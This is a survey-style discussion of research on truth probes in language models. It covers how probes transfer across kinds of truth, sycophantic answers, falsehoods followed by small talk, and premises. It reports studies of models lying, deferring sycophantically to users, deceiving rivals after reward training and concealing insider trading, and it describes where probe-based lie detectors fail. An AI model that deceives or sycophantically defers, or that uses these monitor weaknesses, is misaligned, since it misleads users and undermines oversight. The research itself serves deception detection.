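When someone glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without working it out, they usually have no belief about whether it is correct, though they could form one in a few seconds. A language model may be in a similar position when it reaches the end of an equation. It has only a fixed number of layers in which to process the text, and Poulis and colleagues did not ask it to check anything in their basic test. If so, the probe would fail because the model had not formed a belief for it to detect, and the failure would not be evidence either way about whether the model's beliefs are stable.

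Multi-step arithmetic fits this explanation fairly well. True and false equations with two or three operations overlapped heavily, even along the directions that Poulis and colleagues had trained on those equations. A linear probe can miss some encodings, but there was no sign that another direction clearly separated the true equations from the false ones.

The probe trained on five-city counting, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.82, and it probably wasn't doing the counting itself. If the activation contained only the stated number and the actual number of matching cities, a linear probe could add and subtract them but couldn't easily test whether they were equal, because the stated number could be too high or too low. The model had therefore probably made at least part of the comparison. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 suggests that it encoded the result differently from its results for two-city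 lists, and the gap between 0.82 and 1 may come from counts it didn't finish.

We can't infer from an AUROC of 0.82 how many statements the model had worked out. Suppose it had a firm verdict on 40% of them, which the probe scores 1 or −1, and no verdict on the other 60%, which the probe scores 0. In 36% of the pairs of one true and one false statement (0.6 × 0.6), both score 0, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The probe ranks the other 64% correctly, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. A model with a weak leaning on every statement could produce the same score. The first model would have ordinary beliefs about some of the lists and none about the rest, while the second would be somewhat unsure about them all.

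Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking the model about each list and comparing its answers with the probe's scores. If the model had finished only some of the counts, its answers should be reliable where the probe's scores are extreme and close to guesses where the scores are near zero. Researchers could also let the model write out the count before it reads the statement again. If a probe trained on simple facts then works, the earlier failure probably came from the missing computation. If the model judges the statements correctly but that probe still fails and a newly trained one succeeds, the model encodes its judgments differently.

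## Kinds of truth and sycophantic answers

"Paris is in France" is true because of how the world is, "a triangle has three sides" is true by definition, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether language models represent these kinds of truth in the same way, and whether the same probes detect lies. They argue that earlier researchers disagreed about whether a general truth direction exists because each side was partly right. They hypothesize that some directions separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some do so in only one, and many fall in between. A probe trained in one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in others even if a general direction exists.

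### Five kinds of truth

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong" | The same action: "This is wrong" |

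Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the statements of the first four kinds, about 1,200 of each. It made the false versions in several ways, such as changing a number or swapping a name, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting "not". The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection of everyday moral judgments. Their labels record what people generally consider wrong, so a probe that detects common opinion would fit them just as well as one that detects moral truth.

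For most statements, Ying and colleagues presented the text as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's reply to "Please tell me a fact". They averaged the layer 33 activations over the reply's tokens and trained probes on them by logistic regression. They picked this layer and method because this combination gave the best transfer among kinds of truth, so the choice somewhat favours those transfers over transfers to other data.

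### Two special kinds of lie

A sycophantic model goes along with the user's views at the expense of accuracy. To collect sycophantic answers, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU and recorded its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who stated a preferred answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. They paired it with an honest reply to the same question and biography, but with the expert preferring the model's original answer.

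In both replies the model agrees with the user, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model changed its answer to agree with the user on only 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when its first answer was confident or correct. To exclude guesses, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. Results were similar when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

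The "expectation-inverted" set places ordinary true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

### Where the probes transferred

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-back examples from its own domain. The table shows what happened elsewhere.

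| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds | Sycophantic answers | About 0.55 |
| Any of the five kinds | Expectation-inverted | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic answers | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five kinds | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

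The probes for the five kinds also worked on some but not all of three earlier tests in which models deceived someone to reach a goal, for example by concealing insider trading. Ying and colleagues conclude from the last row that a general direction exists and that training on one domain had failed to find it.

The score of 0.28 is largely due to the labels. If we relabel the expectation-inverted set by whether each statement is factually true and train again, logistic regression finds the same direction with the opposite sign, and the score becomes 0.72. So a probe trained on statements from a "dishonest person" does learn something about ordinary truth.

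The same relabelling means that, to score well on the expectation-inverted set, the probe trained on all domains has to rank false statements above true ones whenever the prompt calls for dishonesty. If the statements were labelled by fact, its AUROC there would be close to 0. On this set, the direction that works in every domain tracks whether the reply follows the instruction, so it is not a direction for factual truth. A universal truth direction would have to pass the same test with factual labels. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled instructed falsehoods by fact, and their probe reached 0.98 on characters it had not seen in training.

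### Lying to the user or believing the user

The poor transfer to sycophantic answers counts against a truth probe only if the model still treats its original answer as true. If the expert has changed its judgment, it treats both replies in a pair as true. A perfect probe of its judgments would then score about 0.5, close to the observed 0.55.

A rational agent would often change its mind here. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 and each of B, C and D 0.15. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly, says D. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of D is:

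0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.067 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.067) ≈ 0.68

The model had given A a probability above 50%, so the question would pass the confidence filter, even though the model should now answer D. The filter on correct answers doesn't solve this either, because the model can't verify that its answer was right.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly updating of this kind, with too much weight on the user's word. They took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models also followed the claim when it came from other sources, and they followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a more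 trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues separated the influence of the user's evidence from that of the user's approval. They told the models that only correctness would affect their score, and that either the user would see the answer and could respond, or only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, so the models deferred to the user even when the user wouldn't see the answer. Approval might matter more in an ordinary conversation that doesn't mention scoring.

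They also looked for a shared mechanism in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only sycophantic examples, they found 1,000 weights whose removal should make such answers less likely, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities remained close to normal, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy search on new samples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

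Some evidence still points to a special role for the user, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a neutral third party did. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model thinks beyond its output.

A probe trained on sycophantic answers separates them from honest ones almost perfectly, but that doesn't prove the model "knows" it is lying. In Ying and colleagues' pairs, the lies are exactly the cases where the user contradicts the model's original answer. A probe could detect that conflict even if the model had changed its mind, just as someone persuaded by a colleague still remembers having disagreed. To tell lying from a change of mind, researchers could ask the model, in the same conversation, to solve a further problem that depends on the answer, and see which answer it uses.

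The failure might also come from the exam questions. Bao and colleagues' result makes this less likely, since probes trained on simple facts did transfer to MMLU in a smaller Llama model. A direct check would test the same factual probes on right and wrong answers to the same questions, with no expert in the prompt. If the probes score well there, adding the expert causes the failure.

### The effect of post-training

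Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama-70B and found that probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. In Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Probe directions also became less aligned in two pairs of Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more strongly.

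They suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But a lower transfer score doesn't show how the change in geometry would make a model defer more often. Another explanation is that post-training makes models more likely to treat a user's statements as evidence. The chat model would then more often treat the expert's answer as true, and a factual probe would have less to detect. The base model's score of 0.74 does suggest that sycophantic answers and ordinary falsehoods share some structure, because those probes weren't trained on sycophantic examples.

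### A better measure of similarity

Probes for different domains often have almost no ordinary cosine similarity, even when they transfer well. Ying and colleagues attribute this to how the activations are distributed. Each activation in Llama-70B has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions without classifying anything differently.

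Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For two probes a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/(1 + 100), or −0.98, so they look like opposites. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The probes rank almost all of the data the same way because the activations hardly vary along the second axis.

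Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. This is good evidence that datasets can share a direction even when their ordinary cosines are small, like those Azizian and colleagues reported.

But the high figure is less surprising than it looks, because aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores, which makes the measure the correlation between those scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so a second probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first's will classify it well too. The measure also requires labelled examples from the test domain, so researchers can't use it to predict that a probe will fail on a new kind of lie.

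### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations and tested what remained. Their first procedure, Stratified INLP, begins with a probe trained on all domains. They scale its direction v to length 1 and delete it from every activation h:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

They then train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and repeat. The first five directions were all accurate across domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

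Next, they deleted directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes remained accurate in their own domain but were close to chance in the others, so the probes had found domain-specific directions.

INLP can find more truth directions than the model has codes for truth. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 1) and falsehood by (−1, −1), while topic adds or subtracts 3 in the second coordinate. The truths lie at (1, 4) and (1, −2), and the falsehoods at (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). Logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights learns the direction (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves the truths with 4 and −2 in the second coordinate and the falsehoods with 2 and −4, so a second probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and yields a second "truth direction" from the same code. Ying and colleagues accept that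 INLP is not an ideal way to erase a concept, and chose it because it yields several accurate directions at right angles to one another.

Their second procedure uses LEACE, a method that changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth, such as logical truth, and then retrained probes on every domain. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, while each of the other probes still worked perfectly in its own domain. These probes still transferred to some domains but failed completely on others, and the failures depended on which kind of truth had been erased.

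They then looked for the simplest set of shared directions that would reproduce all of these scores. The best fit relied mainly on directions shared by three to six domains and gave little weight to one shared by all of them. This supports the middle of their spectrum more than its general end. Most of the overlap between domains seems to come from directions that each cover only some of the domains, and a probe trained on all the domains may be combining several of these directions.

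### Found or constructed

Ying and colleagues are right that a failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, as Poulis and colleagues' results on negation showed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this more cleanly with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies can't learn which one to follow. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at identifying the true bit with rivals, while a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000.

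In another model, two probes were 100% accurate with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A perfect score in the training context therefore doesn't determine how a probe will score in another.

The opposite inference, that a successful joint probe shows a general code, is much weaker. The probe may only add up unrelated codes, as in the earlier toy example, in which case the researcher created the general direction by choosing which domains to combine. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is open to this objection because they tested it on new examples from the domains used in training. Answering the objection requires testing a probe on whole tasks left out of training, as Liu and colleagues did.

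This objection is weak for the five kinds of truth. If their codes were unrelated, a probe for definitions would score about 0.5 on empirical facts, but it scores 0.99 without any joint training. The overlap is therefore in the model, although it may include a confound such as plausibility or compliance with the request for a fact. For sycophantic answers, the score is about 0.55, which is what we would expect if the codes were unrelated, so the researchers may have constructed the general direction in that case.

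Even a constructed direction must be built from information that the model encodes. Jayabahu also tested a version of the game in which Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance up to layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, so joint training could not produce a truth signal before the model had computed the answer. From layer 28 onward, a probe trained on some wordings of the problem also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on others. In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may simply read a copy of it.

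Ordinary training also gives a reason to expect a general truth direction. Ravfogel et al., in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the text has been true so far. In a small artificial setting, networks first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. The same pressure could produce one encoding of truth for many topics, but it gives less reason to expect that encoding to cover answers that defer to a mistaken professor.

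A direction that separates true from false statements in every domain might still have no effect on what the model does. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by steering, or shifting activations along a direction, as Marks and Tegmark had. For each of about 1,000 factual questions, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%.

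They offer two explanations. The first is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. This fits the finding that the direction for sycophancy did even more harm. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. With this second explanation, they largely concede that the general direction is a construction. They can accept this because they define a truth direction only by what a probe can decode, but the general direction would not satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

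The steering result does not prove that the model ignores the general direction. The steering had a small effect, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in a Gemma model simply told to deceive rivals. Steering along the direction that better predicted the truth affected the answers less than steering along the one trained only on allies. But this steering added the same vector on every trial, whatever the truth was, so it may only have favoured one answer over the other. That makes it a poor test of whether the model uses the truth.

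Even a constructed direction could be useful for detecting deception if it worked on new kinds of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that searching for a single better probe helped only a little. They trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and compared them on ten datasets of deceptive replies. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is a ceiling because they chose each probe after seeing its results. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

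Natarajan and colleagues did not train one probe on all kinds of deception together, so their results don't rule out a joint direction. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that the probe could still miss a new kind of deception. They add that their five kinds of truth are not the only ones, that statements written by a language model may contain hidden clues, and that their methods can't find nonlinear encodings of truth.

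## Falsehoods earlier in a conversation

Most of the experiments so far applied a probe at the end of a claim, but conversations usually continue after a falsehood. If an assistant says that Paris is in Italy and the conversation then turns to the weather, a probe at the last token can detect the falsehood only if the model has carried information about it forward to that token. Bürger and colleagues, whose classifier did well on short replies, left longer contexts to future work. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that a little harmless conversation after a falsehood made truth probes unreliable.

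### From statements to conversations

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens started with 5,202 true and false statements, affirmative and negated, on six topics. Most of the statements came from earlier research. The researchers put each statement into three short conversational formats that ended with the assistant making the claim, and made a longer version of each conversation by adding unrelated small talk after the claim. They wrote the assistant's replies themselves and counted any falsehood as a lie. Their results therefore concern whether a model represents a claim as false, and have little to do with intentional deception.

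They ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation at the last token in layers 12 to 20. To test a probe on conversations about cities, they trained it on another format, leaving out all statements about cities. They did the same for every topic and averaged the results.

Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Bürger and colleagues' classifier had the same difficulty. Training on one of the short conversational formats didn't help, so the difference between isolated sentences and dialogue can't be the main cause. Overfitting was another possible cause, because there were fewer training examples than the 4,096 numbers in each activation. But when Ichmoukhamedov and Martens repeated some experiments with only the 100 directions of greatest variance, transfer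 improved slightly and the pattern remained.

### Centring the activations

Before training and testing the probes, the researchers subtracted the average activation from each activation, separately for every format and topic. This removes any uniform shift in the scores, so a cut-off that suits one format but not another can't explain the poor results on longer conversations.

Centring also means that the probe as it stands can't work on a single new conversation. The average of one activation is that activation, so subtracting it leaves zero whether the claim is true or false. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens point out that a working detector would need another way to infer the centre, or a separate cut-off for each format.

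### What reaches the last token

Each longer conversation begins with a short one, and later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the activations over the false claim are the same in both. A probe applied at the token where the short conversation ended would give the same score as before. Later tokens can still access whatever the model had registered about the claim through attention. The failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the model had no belief about the claim or had lost it.

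Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the falsehood. This is plausible because a model uses the last token's activation mainly to predict the next token, and the location of Paris hardly affects what someone will say about the weather. Their plots fit this explanation, though they don't measure attention. The longer conversations occupied a much smaller area than the short ones along the two directions in which the short ones varied most.

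A weaker signal can make a probe much less accurate even if the truth direction stays the same. Suppose truths score 1 and falsehoods −1 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. A cut-off at zero classifies about 98% of claims correctly. If the averages shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 while the noise stays the same, accuracy falls to about 58%. If the direction has changed instead, a new probe trained on the longer conversations should do much better at the same token.

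Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumption that a model preserves information about truth until the last token. They would rather probe the model at the point where a statement becomes true or false, such as just after "in the" in "Boston is in the US". However, researchers don't know this point in advance, and ordinary probes assign confident labels even to words such as "the" and "of", before the sentence has made a claim. Scanning every token would therefore cause false alarms, about five in a 500-token conversation if the rate were 1% per token.

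A simpler option is to apply the probe at the end of each reply. Von Klinski and colleagues adapted a truth probe to chat by placing its training statements in the assistant's turn and reading the token that marks the end of the turn. In Llama-3.3-70B, these changes raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.628 to 0.899 on replies that included the false claims of role-played characters. The end-of-turn token has little meaning of its own and is the same in every reply. It also stays next to the claim however long the conversation continues, so a monitor could score each reply as it ends and keep the result.

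### Adding a closing phrase

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens still read the last token, but they ended every conversation, short or long, with the same phrase, which asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. They then trained new probes on the short conversations and tested them on the longer ones.

| Training data | Test data | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | Short conversations | Good |
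| Plain statements | Longer conversations | Very poor |
| Short conversations | Longer conversations | Poor |
| Short, with a phrase about counting letters | Longer, with the same phrase | Better than with no phrase |
| Short, with a phrase about truth and lies | Longer, with the same phrase | Much better than with no phrase |

The phrase about truth and lies improved transfer to the longer version of every format in both models. It also made the plots of short and longer conversations much more alike. However, transfer between some short formats dropped slightly.

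As a control, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used an instruction to count the letters in the conversation. It helped, but less than the phrase about truth. They conclude that giving all conversations the same ending is useful in itself. But counting letters also requires the model to go back over the text, so the instruction may have drawn its attention to the falsehood too. Testing a fixed remark with no instruction, such as "The weather is mild today", would show how much of the gain comes from a shared ending alone.

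The letter-counting result also matters for the question of belief, because it suggests that some information about truth reaches the last token even when the model isn't asked about it. A probe trained with the truth phrase may detect the answer that the model is about to give to a question about lies. That can't explain the improvement from the letter-counting phrase, since the number of letters has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

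The truth phrase also changes what the probe may be measuring. "Paris is in Italy" and "this conversation contains a falsehood" are different propositions. When the assistant makes only one claim, whether that claim is true determines whether the conversation contains a falsehood. In a conversation with one true claim and one false one, a single score at the end couldn't classify each claim separately.

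### Asking whether a statement is correct

To study how a question affects single statements, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the final colon. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts were almost at right angles to those for the same statements without the question. Probes trained on single facts without the question did much worse in some layers when it was added. But differently worded questions about truth produced closely aligned directions.

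The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC of probes trained on one-step equations from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simple factual tasks. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low with or without a question. The benefit differed in two Gemma models, where the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks to classify simple facts.

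In further tests, replacing the final colon with a full stop barely changed the direction. Removing "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement, brought the direction back close to the one found without a question. So asking the question beforehand was not enough to change the direction at the end of the statement.

Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the activation at the statement's full stop is the same in the full prompt as it would be if the prompt ended there. True and false statements therefore differ along the familiar direction at that full stop, and along an almost perpendicular direction at the colon after "Answer". The encoding changes between these two tokens, but the model receives no evidence about Paris there, and nothing suggests that its verdict changes.

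Poulis and colleagues also replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or the meaningless "Green table running bright", keeping "Answer:" at the end. Both replacements changed the direction in most layers, though less than questions about truth did, and neither improved transfer between tasks as those questions did. Much of the change in direction may therefore come from extra words and the cue to answer, while better transfer depends on asking about truth. This is consistent with the letter-counting result, because those conversations originally had different endings, which a shared phrase could make more alike, whereas all of Poulis and colleagues' statements already ended with a full stop.

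Better transfer might mean that the question brings out a general representation of truth. It might also mean that the probe detects whether the coming answer is affirmative or negative, since every task now ends with that choice. The directions for "True or false?" and yes-or-no questions are similar, so the probe is unlikely to follow one particular word, but "true" and "yes" are both affirmative. Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would help to separate the two explanations, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "no". A probe that detects affirmative answers should rank false statements above true ones on this question, while a probe that detects truth should still rank true statements higher.

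### Standing beliefs and judgements on demand

People aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely comes to mind. Philosophers call this a standing, or dispositional, belief. It becomes occurrent, or active, when he sees a plaid tie and judges it hideous. Someone who could read only Harry's current thoughts while he was eating breakfast would find nothing about ties, even though he still has an opinion on them.

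In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, suggesting that a network would encode standing attitudes in its weights and active ones in its activations. A truth probe reads activations, so its failure after small talk shows at most that the model isn't currently representing the claim as false in a way the probe can read. The weights don't change during a conversation, so small talk can't erase a standing belief that they encode.

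This division works well for facts like the location of Paris but less well for things a model learns during a conversation. If a user says that a meeting is on Thursday, the weights contain no record of it. The information is in the activations at the earlier tokens, which later tokens can attend to. These activations serve as a memory even when they don't affect what the model is currently writing. Information about whether something the assistant said ten lines ago was true could remain available in the same way without appearing in the activations at the last token.

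The closing phrase resembles a reminder. It mentions truth and lies but doesn't tell the model which claims are false, so if the probe then separates true from false claims, the model must have got the relevant information from its weights or the earlier text. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) observe in *Belief* that people can access some standing beliefs more easily than others, and that different prompts trigger recall differently. So a question about lies might well help the model recall that a claim is false more than a request to count letters would.

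But a question can also cause someone to form a new judgement. Most people have never considered whether there are fewer than 11 planets, yet they can answer at once because they know there are eight. Some philosophers say these people already believed the answer implicitly, because they could quickly derive it from something they explicitly believed. By contrast, people usually have no belief about a complicated equation until they have worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no sharp line between these cases, because speed of derivation is a matter of degree.

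For simple facts, the question probably elicits a judgment that the model can already make. Probes separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly without any question, so the model must process the relevant fact unprompted. For multi-step arithmetic, a question is more likely to prompt a new calculation, which the model may not finish. When Poulis and colleagues asked a model whether three-step equations were correct, even a probe trained on those equations with that question had an AUROC of only 0.59.

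A judgement made when asked can also differ from a standing belief. In Schwitzgebel's example, Juliet sincerely judges that the races are equally intelligent, but this judgement diverges from the dispositions that make up her belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on answers to a follow-up question. Probes that read a model's answer to such a question provide evidence about what the model judges when asked, which may not match what it relies on elsewhere.

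Repeating a question can change a probe's reading while the answer stays the same. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a quiz question was correct, then applied it unchanged to later answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, 81 wrong answers remained wrong after the user asked the model to answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions, as if the answers were now more likely to be correct. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. The result didn't hold up on new questions in four other models, so it may not be common. Still, it shows that a higher reading after a repeated question need not mean the model has reconsidered the claim.

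Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a model uses a fact without asking it to judge one. After the assistant has said that Paris is in Italy and the conversation has moved on, a user could ask which language to practise for a trip to Paris. If the model recommends French, it has relied on the true location even though nobody has mentioned truth or lies. If it recommends Italian, it may have accepted the false claim, or it may only be keeping its answers consistent. Researchers could then copy the conversation up to the language question, ask where Paris is instead, and check whether the model's answer agrees with its advice.

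## Premises and conversations that reverse the probe's reading

Some text can give a model reason to revise a belief. If a model is uncertain when New York has its shortest days, a premise that the city is in the northern hemisphere should raise its confidence that the answer is December. Small talk about the weather, by contrast, gives it no reason to revise a belief about where Paris is.

When earlier text changes the probe's reading of a statement, the model may have updated on evidence or taken on a role, or the reading may have drifted, meaning that it changed without a reason in the text. Drift is incompatible with a stable verdict, but updating on evidence is not. A change of role is harder to classify because the model may treat a claim as true only as part of the role. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what a rational believer would do after reading the same text.

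### Premises before a conclusion

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how premises affect a probe's reading of a conclusion. Some prompts contained a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. This was followed by premises like "December is during the winter for New York", each labelled correct or incorrect, and then one of the possible answers. Other prompts described pictures that the models couldn't see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" came before the conclusion "The children are wet".

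The researchers gave the models each conclusion on its own, after premises called correct, and after the same premises called incorrect. Two further versions replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random letters. The researchers trained several kinds of linear probe on two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B.

Let p(h) be the probe's probability for the conclusion alone, and p(h; q) its probability after a premise called correct. The premise effect is the difference:

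PE = p(h; q) − p(h)

Adding a premise should raise a truth probe's probability for a conclusion the premise supports and lower it for one the premise contradicts. In Llama-2-7B, this happened even with a logistic regression probe trained only on conclusions without premises. The probe gave supported science answers an average probability of 0.78 and contradicted ones 0.24, compared with 0.50 across both kinds without premises.

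It is less obvious how a rational believer should react when the prompt calls a true premise incorrect. Someone who trusts the prompt should lose confidence in the conclusion that the premise supported, but someone who knows that December is a winter month in New York should ignore the prompt's claim that it isn't. Schouten and colleagues scored the probes against both policies, which no model can follow at once. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. Trusting the prompt in this way is reasonable for the pictures, where the prompt is the only source of information, but less so for school science.

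For facts that a model already knows, even a true premise should have little effect. Probability theory gives the size of the change:

P(H | Q) − P(H) = P(not Q) × [P(H | Q) − P(H | not Q)]

If a person is already 99% sure of a premise Q, learning Q can change their confidence in a claim H by at most one percentage point. A large premise effect on a science question therefore suggests that the model didn't know the premise, or knew it but hadn't applied it to the question. In the second case the premise works as a reminder, like the one Egan's man needed about computers and electricity. The effect might also arise because the probe responds to what follows from the text, whether or not the model accepts it.

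A model could in principle keep its original judgment in some layers and form an updated one in others, but Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe performed above chance without being affected by the premises.

### Text that should make no difference

Random letters say nothing about daylight in New York, so a rational believer would ignore them. To measure how far the probes fell short of this, Schouten and colleagues compared the effect of irrelevant text with that of the real premise:

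error = |p(h; irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |PE|

Suppose a conclusion scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after its premise. If random letters move it to 0.65, the error is the ratio of the two shifts, 0.15 / 0.3, or 0.5. For the Llama-2-7B probe described above, the average error was 1.04 for random letters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so irrelevant text moved the reading about as much as the real premises did. Training a probe on conclusions with premises lowered these errors to 0.52 and 0.58. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

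These figures may exaggerate the problem. When a real premise moves the reading by only 0.02, a change of the same size after random letters counts as an error of 1. Some of the "unrelated" premises were also about the same subject as the question. For example, a question about visibility in fog came with "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which a sensible reader could take into account. Neither point fully explains the effect of random letters, which is the clearest sign of drift in these experiments.

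Context can change a model's answers as well as a probe's readings. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to factual questions with and without a preceding statement. When the statement was false, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4%. The model may have wrongly trusted the statement as evidence. But accuracy also fell when the statement was true, and even when it was the answer the model had given without context. A rational believer would not have changed their mind in that last case, because their own earlier answer is no evidence against itself.

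### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the conclusion. For premises labelled correct in the prompt, they shifted Llama-2-13B's activations towards falsity in layers 8 to 14, then used the same direction to read the conclusion.

A rational person who doubts a premise becomes less confident in the conclusions it supports and more confident in those it contradicts. Likewise, the probe's probability for supported conclusions fell, by at most about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted conclusions rose. If the change to the premise had merely carried over to later tokens, both probabilities would have fallen, so the later layers must have combined the altered premise with its logical relation to the conclusion.

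Schouten and colleagues' experiment comes closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use than Marks and Tegmark's, in which a shift changed the label of the same statement. Here a changed premise affected a different statement, as a changed belief would. But the effect was modest, and Schouten and colleagues measured it only with the probe, without checking whether the model's answers also changed.

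### Rotation and rescaling

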